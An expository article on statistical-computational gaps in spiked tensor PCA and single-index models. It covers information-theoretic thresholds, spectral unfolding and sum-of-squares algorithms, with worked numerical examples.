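# Information-computation gaps in learning tensor and single-index targets

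## What is an information-computation gap, and which learning problems show it?

An information-computation gap, also called a statistical-computational gap, is a range of sample sizes or signal strengths in which a statistical task is possible in principle but no known algorithm performs it in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Such gaps appear when a small structure is hidden in a large amount of random data, such as a tight-knit group in a network or one informative direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

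Suppose the hidden structure is a direction, a unit vector θ in d dimensions whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. Exhaustive search computes how well each of the 2^d sign patterns fits the data and keeps the best. This needs very little data, but for d = 10,000 the number of candidates has more than 3,000 digits, which is far too many to check. An efficient method has to compute a vector that points towards θ directly from the data, typically as the leading eigenvector of some matrix or the end point of a long series of small improvements. This often requires a much stronger signal than exhaustive search does.

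Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, introduces the gap with the planted clique problem. Each pair of N vertices is joined with probability 1/2, then m vertices are chosen at random and all joined to each other. The random edges alone form no clique much larger than 2 log₂ N, so exhaustive search identifies the planted clique once m is slightly above that size. The best polynomial-time algorithms need m of order √N. For a million vertices, these thresholds are about 40 and about 1,000. The task is impossible for any method below 40 and becomes easy around 1,000, and the literature calls the regime in between "hard".

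The hardness of the middle regime is only conjectured. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists there would settle the P versus NP question, so the evidence that the gap is real has to be indirect. The gap is also a feature of high dimension. Wein notes that such gaps tend not to appear in classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as the number of samples grows.

### The spiked tensor and the single-index model

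A tensor of order k is an array of numbers with k indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. In 2014 Emile Richard and Andrea Montanari proposed a simple model of a signal inside a noisy tensor. It goes by the name of the spiked tensor model, or tensor PCA, after principal component analysis, the standard search for a dominant direction in data. One observes

Y = λ√d θ^⊗k + G.

The entry of the tensor θ^⊗k at position (i₁, …, i_k) is the product of the corresponding k entries of θ. G is Gaussian noise with entries of order one, and λ is the signal strength. Exhaustive search scores every unit vector x by ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of Y and x^⊗k, and keeps the x with the highest score. Among the exponentially many wrong directions, the highest score from noise alone is about √d. The factor √d in the model therefore makes the true direction's score comparable to this when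 λ is of order one.

The model is motivated by methods for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables. These methods often compute a tensor of higher-order moments from the data, and that tensor is a low-rank signal plus sampling fluctuations. Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, attribute this motivation to Richard and Montanari.

In a single-index model, the data are pairs (x, y), where the input x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions and the label y depends on x only through the projection z = w·x onto a hidden unit vector w. If y = z plus noise, this is linear regression. If y is the sign of z, it is one-bit compressed sensing, and if y = |z|, it is phase retrieval, the reconstruction of a signal from magnitudes alone. The noise can also be multiplicative, as in y = ξz with an independent random factor ξ. In the basic setting, the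 learner knows how y depends on z but doesn't know w. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that brute-force search finds w up to error ε from about d/ε² samples, whatever the form of the dependence. Polynomial-time methods match this power of d when y is an increasing function of z, but for some other functions the best of them need a higher power.

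Success can mean detection or recovery. Detection means telling data with a hidden signal from pure noise. Wein distinguishes strong detection, where the probability of error tends to zero, from weak detection, where the test beats a random guess by a fixed margin. Recovery means estimating the hidden vector. An estimator achieves weak recovery if its correlation with the hidden vector stays above some positive constant as d grows, and strong recovery if the correlation tends to one. (For even k the sign does not matter, because θ and −θ produce the same tensor.) A random direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the hidden vector, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, so even weak recovery is a substantial improvement on guessing.

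Detecting a planted structure can be easier than recovering it. If the planted group in a graph is denser than its surroundings but not a full clique, then in some regimes counting all the edges reveals that a group exists, but no known fast method can find its members. In the spiked tensor problem, detection and recovery become feasible at the same scale, at least for methods with direct access to the data.

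### The spiked matrix

For k = 2 the spiked tensor is a matrix, and here the gap closes. Take the noise symmetric and divide Y by √d, which gives

Y/√d = λθθᵀ + W,

where W has entries of variance 1/d. For large d the eigenvalues of W fill the interval from −2 to 2, with a density shaped like a semicircle. The signal λθθᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, λ. One would therefore guess that the signal shows up in the spectrum once λ exceeds 2, and a plain comparison of norms guarantees no more than that. Bandeira (2025), in *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities*, uses this example to show how far such comparisons fall short, because the true transition is at λ = 1. Below it the largest eigenvalue stays at 2. Above it the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest and sits at λ + 1/λ.

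The reason fits in a few lines. An eigenvalue t of λθθᵀ + W that lies outside the spectrum of W must satisfy

λ · θᵀ(t − W)⁻¹θ = 1.

The vector θ has no special relation to the eigenvectors of W, so for large d the quadratic form is close to the unweighted average of 1/(t − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of W. For the semicircle, that average is g(t) = (t − √(t² − 4))/2. Since g falls from 1 at t = 2 towards 0 as t grows, the equation g(t) = 1/λ has a solution t > 2 exactly when λ > 1. The identity g + 1/g = t then gives t = λ + 1/λ.

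Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, proved a general theorem of this type for a wide class of noise matrices, along with a counterpart for eigenvectors. Here, the squared correlation between the top eigenvector and θ tends to 1 − 1/λ² above the transition and to zero below it. At λ = 2 the top eigenvalue is 2.5 and the squared correlation is 0.75. At λ = 1.1 the eigenvalue has moved only to about 2.009, but the eigenvector already has a correlation of about 0.42 with θ. The correlation tends to one only if λ grows without bound, so even in the matrix case strong recovery requires a little more signal than weak recovery. Below the transition, none of the other eigenvectors carries information about the signal either, according to *Eigenvectors of Deformed Wigner Random Matrices* (2018).

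This jump is called the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who found it in sample covariance matrices. In 2007, Delphine Féral and Péché established it for a rank-one signal in a symmetric noise matrix, as *Outlier eigenvalues and eigenvectors of generalized Wigner matrices with finite-rank perturbations* (2026) recounts.

There is no gap here because the unit vector x with the highest score ⟨Y, xxᵀ⟩ is the top eigenvector of Y, which a computer can find quickly by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by Y. Exhaustive search over all directions would find the same vector. *Randomstrasse101* (Bandeira, Kireeva and colleagues, 2025) notes that below λ = 1, for many natural distributions of a dense hidden vector, no method detects the signal reliably, regardless of computing time. A gap reappears if θ is sparse, with only s non-zero entries, where s is much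 smaller than d but much larger than √d. In the covariance version of this sparse problem, which Wein describes, detection is possible at any fixed signal strength, but the known polynomial-time methods work only above the BBP transition.

The polynomial gap appears for k ≥ 3, where the top-scoring direction still exists but no efficient algorithm for computing it is known.

### From signal strength to sample size

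The spiked tensor comes with a signal strength and the single-index model with a number of samples. A short calculation puts them on one scale. Suppose that instead of a single tensor one receives n independent noisy copies,

Tᵢ = θ^⊗k + Gᵢ, for i = 1, …, n,

each with noise entries of variance one. In the average of the copies the signal is still θ^⊗k, while the noise has variance 1/n. Multiply the average by √n and the result is √n θ^⊗k + G, with noise of variance one again. This is the spiked tensor with λ√d = √n, and therefore

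n = λ²d.

The average of the n samples is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information the samples contain about the signal. Dudeja and Hsu observe that one can also generate n valid samples from the average without knowing θ, by drawing n fresh noise tensors, shifting them so that they sum to zero, and adding each one to the average. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) uses the same fact to move between the one-sample and many-sample versions of the problem.

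Three signal strengths matter for the spiked tensor, and Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, state them in the normalisation used above. Exhaustive search succeeds once λ exceeds a constant, which one proves by bounding how well pure noise can imitate a signal. The best polynomial-time algorithms, many of which rearrange the tensor into a matrix and look at its spectrum, need λ of order d^((k−2)/4). Plain local methods, such as gradient descent from a random starting point, have guarantees only from about d^((k−2)/2), though Das and Schramm show that a local method with suitable averaging does better. Putting each value into n = λ²d gives the sample sizes:

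| Method | Signal strength λ | Sample size n | n for d = 10,000, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1 | d | 10^4 |
| Best known polynomial-time methods | d^((k−2)/4) | d^(k/2) | 10^8 |
| Plain local methods, random start | d^((k−2)/2) | d^(k−1) | 10^12 |

All entries hold up to constants and, in places, logarithmic factors. In the worked case, the signal strengths are 1, 100 and 10,000. Ten thousand copies of the tensor contain enough information to find θ, but the fastest known algorithms need 100 million, and a naive local search needs a trillion. Without the low-rank structure, estimating a mean tensor of order k = 4 would take about d^k copies, here 10^16, so efficient algorithms exploit some of the structure but not all of it. They need d^((k−2)/2) times the information-theoretic minimum number of samples, a factor that is 1 for matrices (k = 2) and grows with k.

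Papers in this area disagree about what λ means, and anyone who compares their thresholds without converting will be off by powers of d. Bandeira, for example, takes a hidden vector with entries ±1 and lets λ be the size of the signal in each single entry of the tensor. Since each entry of θ has size 1/√d, each entry of λ√d θ^⊗k has size λ√d · d^(−k/2), so the conversion is

entrywise strength = λ · d^((1−k)/2).

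In this convention the three thresholds are d^((1−k)/2), d^(−k/4) and d^(−1/2). For k = 2 all three equal d^(−1/2). Other works call the whole coefficient λ√d the signal strength. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) does this for k = 3, where the statistical limit becomes √d and the efficient one d^(3/4). Crudely treating the tensor as a d × d² matrix requires a coefficient of order d.

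### Hermite polynomials

The single-index model has no tensor in it at first sight. Hermite polynomials bring one out. They are the family of polynomials that suits a Gaussian variable, much as sines and cosines suit a periodic one. With γ for the standard Gaussian density and γ^(k) for its k-th derivative, the normalised Hermite polynomial of degree k is

h_k(z) = (−1)^k γ^(k)(z) / (√(k!) γ(z)).

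Apart from the constant h₀ = 1, the first four are

- h₁(z) = z
- h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2
- h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero and the square of each one averages to one. For instance, h₁h₃ = (z⁴ − 3z²)/√6 averages to zero because z⁴ averages to 3 and z² averages to 1. Every function of z with finite variance has an expansion in these polynomials, and its coefficient at degree k is the average of the function times h_k. For example, z² = 1 + √2 h₂ and z³ = 3h₁ + √6 h₃. The function |z| is symmetric, so its coefficient at degree 1 is zero, and its coefficient at degree 2 is about 0.56.

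These coefficients determine what simple averages of the data reveal about w. Take the matrix y(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, and average it over many samples. The components of x perpendicular to w are independent of the label, so they contribute nothing on average. Only the direction w survives, and the expected matrix is

E[y(z² − 1)] · wwᵀ.

This is a spiked matrix whose spike is w, and the spike's strength is the correlation between the label and h₂, up to a factor of √2. With n samples, the noise in each entry has size about 1/√n, as it would if we averaged n noisy copies, although the entries are no longer independent. Hermite polynomials of higher degree have tensor versions that work the same way. If a label is uncorrelated with h₁ and h₂ but correlated with h₃, the averages of order 1 and 2 don't reveal w, and the first useful average is a noisy tensor of order 3. Damian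 and colleagues accordingly count close variants of tensor PCA among the special cases of their model.

### Four classes of algorithm

Nobody knows how to reason about all polynomial-time algorithms at once, so researchers study the gap for narrower classes, each with precise rules about what an algorithm may do with the data.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns about the data only through approximate averages, without seeing individual data points. It submits a function q with values between 0 and 1 and receives an approximation to the average of q over the data distribution. In the version that Dudeja and Hsu use, if the true average is p, the answer may be off by the larger of 1/n and √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly the error of an average over n real samples, or 0.005 for p = 1/2 and n = 10,000. The error need not be random, and the algorithm must succeed even if an adversary chooses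 it. The algorithm's complexity is measured by the number of queries, and q can be arbitrarily complicated. If the signal in each copy of a spiked tensor is strong enough, one query is therefore enough to detect it, by asking whether any direction fits the copy well. Evaluating that query takes an exhaustive search over directions, but the search doesn't count toward the complexity. The way the data are divided into samples thus matters for SQ algorithms, even though it makes no difference to a method that can average the samples.

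A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm may use only queries of the form y·φ(x), the label times some function of the input. The main example is gradient descent on the squared error (f(x) − y)², whose gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the label appears only multiplied by a function of x. If y = ξz, where ξ is independent noise with mean zero and variance one, then y·φ(x) averages to zero for every φ, and a CSQ algorithm learns nothing about w. A general SQ algorithm can instead use y², whose average for given z is z².

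A low-degree algorithm evaluates a polynomial in the entries of the data, and its degree D measures its complexity. In a graph, for example, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. Wein counts a polynomial as successful at detection if its mean under the signal differs from its mean under pure noise by much more than its standard deviation in either case. "Low" usually means degree of order log d, which is enough to approximate many eigenvalue methods. For the spiked matrix, the sum of the D-th powers of all the eigenvalues, with D even, is a polynomial of degree D in the entries. When λ = 2 and d = 10,000, the noise contributes at most about 10,000 · 2^D to this sum and the outlying eigenvalue contributes 2.5^D, which is larger from D = 42 onwards. The required degree grows in proportion to log d.

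The sum-of-squares hierarchy replaces an optimisation problem, such as finding the unit vector x with the highest score ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩, with an easier one. Instead of a vector, the algorithm looks for a pseudo-expectation, a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial in x up to some degree D as if it were averaging over a distribution of unit vectors. The rule has to be linear, respect the constraint that x has length one, and give no square a negative value, but it need not come from an actual distribution. The best such rule is the solution of a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, whose size *High-dimensional estimation via sum-of-squares proofs* (2018) gives as d^O(D). Raising D excludes more of the rules that match no actual distribution, but the program takes longer to solve. Every unit vector also defines a valid rule, so the optimum is a guaranteed upper bound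 on the score of any direction. Wein points out that the method therefore does more than detection requires, because it has to prove that no direction fits the data better than a certain amount, which in some problems is strictly harder than detecting a signal.

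## How little data would suffice with unlimited computing time?

About d samples suffice in both models, as one might expect because a unit vector in d dimensions has d − 1 free coordinates. An exhaustive search succeeds with some constant times d samples, and every method fails below some smaller constant times d. For the spiked tensor, later work has closed the gap between the two constants.

### The highest score from pure noise

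The search scores each unit vector x by ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩. If Y is pure noise, the score of any fixed x is a standard Gaussian, because the squared entries of x^⊗k add up to one. It exceeds a level t with probability at most e^(−t²/2). But the search keeps the highest-scoring of a huge number of vectors, and that vector's score may be high by chance.

Suppose first that the entries of θ are all ±1/√d. There are 2^d candidates, so the probability that noise alone gives any of them a score above t is at most 2^d · e^(−t²/2). This becomes tiny once t is slightly above √(2 log 2)·√d, or about 1.18√d. The true direction scores λ√d, up to an error of order one, so if λ is above 1.18, a score near λ√d reveals a signal. *Statistical limits of spiked tensor models* (Perry, Wein and Bandeira, 2016) shows that, under the same condition, the top-scoring candidate correlates with θ.

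If θ can be any unit vector, there are infinitely many candidates, so we apply the union bound over an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every point of the sphere lies within distance ε of one of them. Nguyen, Drineas and Tran (2010), in *Tensor sparsification via a bound on the spectral norm of random tensors*, use the standard fact that (1 + 2/ε)^d points are enough. The highest noise score on the net is again of order √d, by the same calculation.

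The points between net points still need a bound. Tomioka and Suzuki (2014), in *Spectral norm of random tensors*, write each of the k factors of x as a net point plus an error of length at most ε, and multiply out. The terms that contain errors add up to at most e^(εk) − 1 times the maximum M over the whole sphere. With ε = log(3/2)/k, this factor is 1/2, so M is at most the maximum over the net plus M/2, and therefore at most twice the maximum over the net. Their final bound is of order √(d·k·log k), or √d for fixed k.

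The argument gives the correct power of d, but its constant is too large. For k = 3 and d = 100, the bound is about 80, but the maximum is about 17. Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, take the exact limit from the theory of spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. In the normalisation used here, the maximum is M_k√d, with M₃ ≈ 1.66 and M₄ ≈ 1.79.

### What the search recovers

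Let x̂ be the vector with the highest score. It scores at least as well as θ does, so

λ√d · ⟨θ, x̂⟩^k + ⟨G, x̂^⊗k⟩ ≥ λ√d + ⟨G, θ^⊗k⟩.

The noise term on the left is at most M_k√d. The one on the right is only of order one, because the noise is independent of θ. Dividing by λ√d gives

⟨θ, x̂⟩^k ≥ 1 − M_k/λ − (a term that vanishes as d grows).

Montanari and Richard proved that the search works once λ exceeds M_k. For k = 3 and λ = 10, their proof guarantees a correlation of at least 0.94. Since n = λ²d, this value of λ corresponds to 100d noisy copies of the tensor. The guaranteed correlation tends to one if λ grows without bound, however slowly, and Das and Schramm note that strong recovery requires λ to diverge.

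### Why far fewer samples fail

Montanari and Richard also give a counting argument for the other half. The sphere has room for at least (1/ε)^(d−1) directions that lie at least ε apart, even if x and −x count as the same direction. Singling out one of them takes (d − 1)·log(1/ε) units of information. How much does a single noisy copy of the tensor supply? The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. For Gaussian noise of variance one it is half the squared distance between the two candidate signals, here at most 2. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then says that any method picks the wrong direction with probability at least

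1 − (2n + log 2) / ((d − 1)·log(1/ε)).

This stays close to one unless n grows in proportion to d. They conclude that when n ≤ d/10, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth is at least 1/32. That rules out an accurate estimate, but a squared distance of 1/32 still corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, so a rough estimate from very few samples may still be possible.

The second-moment method excludes rough estimates too. Draw θ uniformly from the sphere and let L(Y) be the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the observed tensor is more probable with a signal than without one:

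L(Y) = E_x exp(λ√d·⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩ − λ²d/2),

where E_x averages over random unit vectors x. Under pure noise, L has mean one. If the mean of L² also tends to one, L is close to one for almost every noise tensor, and no test does better than a coin flip. To compute that mean, write L² as an average over two independent random directions x and x′. For a fixed pair the exponent is Gaussian in the noise, and taking the average over the noise leaves

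E[L²] = E exp(λ²d·⟨x, x′⟩^k).

Only the overlap t = ⟨x, x′⟩ matters now. It is typically about 1/√d, which makes the exponent about λ²d^(1−k/2), and for k ≥ 3 this vanishes. The danger comes from rare pairs with a large overlap. They have probability of about (1 − t²)^(d/2) but contribute exp(λ²d·t^k). Their total contribution is negligible if

λ²t^k < −½ log(1 − t²) for every t between 0 and 1.

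Montanari, Reichman and Zeitouni (2014), in *On the limitation of spectral methods*, proved that detection is impossible under this condition, which holds for λ up to 0.99 when k = 3 and up to 1.11 when k = 4. Weak recovery is also impossible in this range, because an estimator correlated with θ would have to extract it from data that is statistically indistinguishable from pure noise. For matrices (k = 2), the method rules out only reliable detection, because the trace gives a small advantage over guessing at any λ > 0.

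### The exact constant

The average of L² gives too pessimistic a bound, because rare combinations of signal and noise can dominate it. Perry and colleagues exclude them by keeping only cases where the true direction scores close to λ√d, as it nearly always does. Removing events of vanishing probability cannot change whether detection is possible, but it lowers the exponent from λ²d·t^k to λ²d·t^k/(1 + t^k). For t near one, this roughly halves the exponent, so the bound on λ improves by up to a factor of √2.

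The search also succeeds before λ reaches M_k, because some vector close to θ always scores noticeably higher than θ itself. Tilting x away from θ by a small angle φ lowers the signal's contribution to the score in proportion to φ², but a tilt in the right direction raises the noise's contribution in proportion to φ. This is the tensor version of the early transition in the spiked matrix.

Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane (2018), in *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA*, found the exact threshold λ_c for a uniformly random θ. It is the largest λ for which

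λ²t^k + log(1 − t) + t ≤ 0 for every t from 0 up to 1.

Evaluating the formulas for small k shows how close the earlier bounds had come:

| Value of λ | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection impossible below (second moment) | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Detection impossible below (rare events removed) | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Exact threshold λ_c for weak recovery | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Search succeeds above (tilted directions) | 1.25 | 1.44 |
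| Search succeeds above (noise maximum M_k) | 1.66 | 1.79 |

λ_c corresponds to a sample size of about 1.46d copies for k = 3 and 1.98d for k = 4. The recovery result holds for every k ≥ 3, and above λ_c no estimator achieves a higher correlation than the exhaustive search. For even k ≥ 6, Jagannath and colleagues prove the matching result for detection, that the distance between the two distributions jumps from zero to its maximum at λ_c. For k = 2 the formula gives 1/√2, which is again the BBP transition, because the noise here has independent entries and averaging the two entries for each pair of indices halves its variance.

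In a spiked matrix the correlation rises continuously from zero, but for tensors it jumps at λ_c, to about 0.80 for k = 3 and about 0.90 for k = 4. Jagannath and colleagues explain the jump by computing the highest score among all directions with a given correlation to θ. For k = 4, a second peak appears at a high correlation once λ passes 1.30, but it becomes the highest only once λ passes 1.41. Before that, uninformative directions score best, so the search returns a direction unrelated to θ.

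The constant depends on what the searcher knows about θ. Perry and colleagues show that the threshold grows like √(log k) for a uniformly random direction but never exceeds 1.18 for sign vectors. If only a small fraction of the entries are non-zero, there are fewer candidates, and the threshold falls towards zero as that fraction does.

*Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2026) places the statistical threshold for signal strength per entry at order d^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that is one millionth of the noise in each entry, while the best known fast algorithms require one ten-thousandth. At the statistical threshold, the squared signal summed over all d^k entries is comparable to d, the number of unknowns.

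### Brute-force search in single-index models

Damian and colleagues use a net for single-index models as well. Fix a degree k and let ζ(y) be the average of h_k(z) among samples with label y. The degree must be one for which ζ is not zero everywhere. Write a² for the mean square of ζ(y). In phase retrieval, where y = |z|, the label determines h₂(z) completely, so k = 2 gives a = 1. For one-bit labels, k = 1 gives a² = 2/π. A candidate direction u receives the score

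S(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ ζ(yᵢ)·h_k(u·xᵢ).

For a given z, the average of h_k(u·x) is (u·w)^k·h_k(z), so the expected score is a²(u·w)^k, which has the same form as the signal part of the spiked-tensor score. Once the few extremely large terms in the sum are discarded, a union bound over a net shows that every score is within about a√(d/n) of its expected value, up to logarithmic factors.

The search then chooses the ŵ whose predicted scores a²(u·ŵ)^k best match the observed ones across the entire net. Choosing the direction with the highest score would require more samples, because the expected score is flat near w, where moving away by an angle φ lowers it only by order φ². With an uncertainty η in the scores, the maximum would therefore guarantee only an angle of order √η, and an error ε would require about d/ε⁴ samples. Elsewhere on the sphere the scores change in proportion to φ, so matching them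 there reduces the requirement to d/(a²ε²), again up to logarithms.

The theorem assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on z and has finite variance. It also assumes the searcher knows the exact distribution of y given z, including the noise, since computing ζ requires it. Success means (ŵ·w)² ≥ 1 − ε², which does not require recovering the sign of w.

For one-bit labels, order d samples are also necessary, because each label carries at most one bit and specifying w to within ε takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits, or 3.3d for ε = 0.1. But the factor 1/ε² is not always necessary. If y = z without noise, d samples give d linear equations, which determine w exactly.

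### The cost of the search

For d = 100 and k = 4, about 200 copies of the tensor contain enough information for weak recovery. A net with ε = 0.1 has at most 21^100 points, roughly 10^132. Montanari and Richard's volume bound implies that every such net has at least 10^99 points, so a better construction would not help much. Even a very coarse net with ε = 0.5 has at least 2^99 points, or 6 × 10^29. A machine that scored 10^18 candidates per second would need about 20,000 years to score them all, and each score is a sum over 100 million tensor entries. Doubling d roughly squares the number of points.

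A fast algorithm would have to avoid the list of candidates. Such an algorithm is not ruled out by the fact that maximising ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩ over unit vectors is NP-hard for k ≥ 3. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every tensor Y unless P = NP. The hard instances may be tensors built to encode a difficult logical puzzle, and Gaussian noise need not resemble them. Montanari and Richard point to sparse regression and low-rank matrix completion, which are both intractable in the worst case, although simple methods find the optimal solution for typical statistical data. Jagannath and colleagues remark that the spiked tensor problem is NP-hard for all λ, which can be true only in this worst-case sense, because polynomial-time algorithms recover θ when λ is well above d^((k−2)/4).

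## How strong a signal do polynomial-time methods need to recover a spiked tensor?

Known polynomial-time methods need λ of order d^((k−2)/4). Several quite different algorithms reach this power of d, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method that beats it. Two results from 2025 show that polynomial-time algorithms can make the constant factor arbitrarily small, but a smaller constant requires a higher exponent in the running time.

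### Unfolding a tensor of even order

The simplest of these algorithms rearranges the entries of the tensor Y into a matrix. For k = 4, the entry at position (i₁, i₂, i₃, i₄) moves to row (i₁, i₂) and column (i₃, i₄). For any even k, the first k/2 indices label the row and the other k/2 label the column, so the matrix is square with side d^(k/2).

Let u be the list of all d^(k/2) entries of θ^⊗(k/2). This is a unit vector, and in the new layout the signal becomes λ√d · uuᵀ. So unfolding produces a spiked matrix, only a much larger one. An N × N matrix of independent standard Gaussians has a largest singular value of about 2√N. Here N = d^(k/2), so the noise has norm 2d^(k/4). The signal is larger than that if λ√d > 2d^(k/4), which means

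λ > 2d^((k−2)/4).

As with the spiked matrix in the first section, comparing norms overestimates the required λ by a factor of two. Montanari and Richard proved that for independent noise entries the transition is exactly at λ = d^((k−2)/4). The top singular vector is almost orthogonal to u just below this value, while just above it their correlation stays away from zero as d grows.

For d = 100 and k = 4, the unfolded matrix is 10,000 × 10,000, its noise has norm 200, and the signal has size 10λ. The transition is at λ = 10. At λ = 20, the top singular vector has a squared correlation of about 0.75 with u.

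That vector estimates θ ⊗ θ, so Montanari and Richard unfold again to recover θ. They reshape the vector into a 100 × 100 matrix and take its leading singular vector. In the example, the signal in this matrix has size 0.87. The error has total length 0.5, but it is spread evenly over 10,000 entries of size 0.005, and a 100 × 100 noise matrix with entries of that size has an operator norm of only 0.1. The leading singular vector therefore has a correlation of about 0.998 with θ. At any fixed distance above the transition, this correlation tends to one as d grows.

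The jump from nothing to almost everything is not peculiar to unfolding. Suppose that some algorithm has found a unit vector v with correlation τ to θ. Apply the tensor to k − 1 copies of v, which means computing the vector whose i-th entry is the sum of Y(i, j₂, …, j_k) · v(j₂) ⋯ v(j_k) over all the j's. The signal contributes λ√d · τ^(k−1) · θ. The noise contributes a vector whose length is at most a constant times √d, even if v depends on the noise, by the same net argument that bounds the highest noise score. The relative error is therefore of order

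1/(λτ^(k−1)).

For k ≥ 3, efficient algorithms work only where λ is large, so this error vanishes for any constant τ. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, conclude that the best polynomial-time algorithm should reach a correlation of either zero or one in the limit, and that only the threshold for weak recovery matters. In practice, too, unfolding often supplies the starting point for iterative methods. *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding* (2026) lists power iteration and higher-order orthogonal iteration among these methods.

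### Tensors of odd order

For k = 3 there is no square layout, and the closest is a matrix M with d rows and d² columns. Montanari and Richard showed that noise in a d^q × d^(k−q) layout has a norm of about d^(q/2) + d^((k−q)/2). The longer side dominates, so they recommend a matrix as close to square as possible. For M the noise norm is about d. Comparing this with λ√d gives the guarantee they could prove, which requires λ of order √d. They conjectured that d^(1/4) is enough, as the formula d^((k−2)/4) suggests, and their simulations were consistent with this.

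Hopkins, Shi and Steurer (2015), in *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs*, proved the conjecture, up to a small modification of the algorithm in some cases. To see why the norm is misleading here, look at the d × d matrix MMᵀ, whose top eigenvector is the top left singular vector of M. Without a signal, each diagonal entry of MMᵀ is a sum of d² squares and is close to d². Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent noise vectors of length d², so it has size d. A symmetric d × d matrix with random entries of size d has norm 2√d · d. Altogether, the noise part of MMᵀ is

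d² · I + (a random matrix of norm about 2d^(3/2)).

The first term makes the norm of M so large, but it is a multiple of the identity, so it doesn't affect the eigenvectors. The signal adds λ²d · θθᵀ. The cross terms between signal and noise have size λd, which is smaller than the signal once λ is large. The remainder is again a spiked matrix, and its spike emerges when λ²d exceeds d^(3/2), or λ > d^(1/4).

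For d = 10,000, the diagonal shift is 10^8, the random part has norm 2 × 10^6 and the signal has size 10^4 · λ². The transition is at λ = 10, whereas the norm comparison would have required about 100. In pure noise, all the eigenvalues of MMᵀ lie within about 2% of 10^8, so repeated multiplication by MMᵀ would take a long time to single out the largest. Hopkins and colleagues subtract the shift first. Their algorithm then runs in time d³ up to logarithmic factors, only slightly longer than reading the tensor takes. At λ = d^(1/4)/ε it reaches a correlation of 1 − O(ε).

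They extended the result to every odd k, with λ of order d^((k−2)/4). Their proof applies a random rotation to the tensor before unfolding it, to deal with sparse signals. They suspect that the rotation is unnecessary but couldn't prove it.

### What sum-of-squares adds

For even k, unfolding also bounds the scores of all directions at once. When k = 4, for example, the score of a direction x in the noise tensor is (x ⊗ x)ᵀ N (x ⊗ x), where N is the unfolded noise, and this can't exceed the norm of N. So a quick computation of that norm certifies that no direction scores above 2d^(k/4) by chance.

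For k = 3 the same certificate is poor. With d = 10,000, the highest noise score is about 166, but the norm of the d × d² matrix only certifies a bound of about 10,100. This is odd, because a random cubic polynomial ought to be a simpler object than a random quartic one. Hopkins and colleagues solved the problem by bounding the cubic polynomial with a quartic one. Cut the noise tensor into d slices G₁, …, G_d, each a d × d matrix. The score of x is then Σᵢ xᵢ · (xᵀGᵢx), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most

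(Σᵢ xᵢ²) · Σᵢ (xᵀGᵢx)² = (x ⊗ x)ᵀ (Σᵢ Gᵢ ⊗ Gᵢ) (x ⊗ x)

for a unit vector x. The matrix in the middle is square with side d². Its average contributes only d to this expression for any unit vector x. The fluctuations around the average are sums of d products, so they have size √d per entry, and the norm of a d² × d² matrix with such entries is about √d · d = d^(3/2). The square root of this is the bound on the score, d^(3/4), up to a factor of (log d)^(1/4) in their proof. For d = 10,000 that is of order 1,000, a tenth of the earlier certificate.

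The sum-of-squares method turns this bound into an algorithm. It searches over pseudo-expectations of degree 4, which are rules that assign averages to polynomials in x as if x were a random unit vector, and picks the one that gives the score ⟨Y, x^⊗3⟩ the highest average. It then returns the direction of the average of x. The analysis resembles that of exhaustive search. The true θ defines a valid rule with a score near λ√d, so the best rule scores at least as high. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument also holds for pseudo-expectations, so noise contributes at most order d^(3/4) to that score. If λ√d is much larger than d^(3/4), nearly all of the score comes from the signal, so the average of (θ·x)³ must be close to one and the average of x must be close to θ.

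Sum-of-squares and unfolding have the same threshold, and for k = 4 Hopkins and colleagues found that degree-4 sum-of-squares does not improve on unfolding. For odd k, sum-of-squares has the advantages of providing a certificate and being robust. Suppose an adversary who has seen the data multiplies M by a d × d matrix that differs from the identity by only about d^(−1/4). The harmless term d² · I then changes by up to d² · d^(−1/4) = d^(7/4) and is no longer a multiple of the identity. This change can exceed the signal, which is d^(3/2) at the threshold, so unfolding can fail. The sum-of-squares algorithm still recovers θ.

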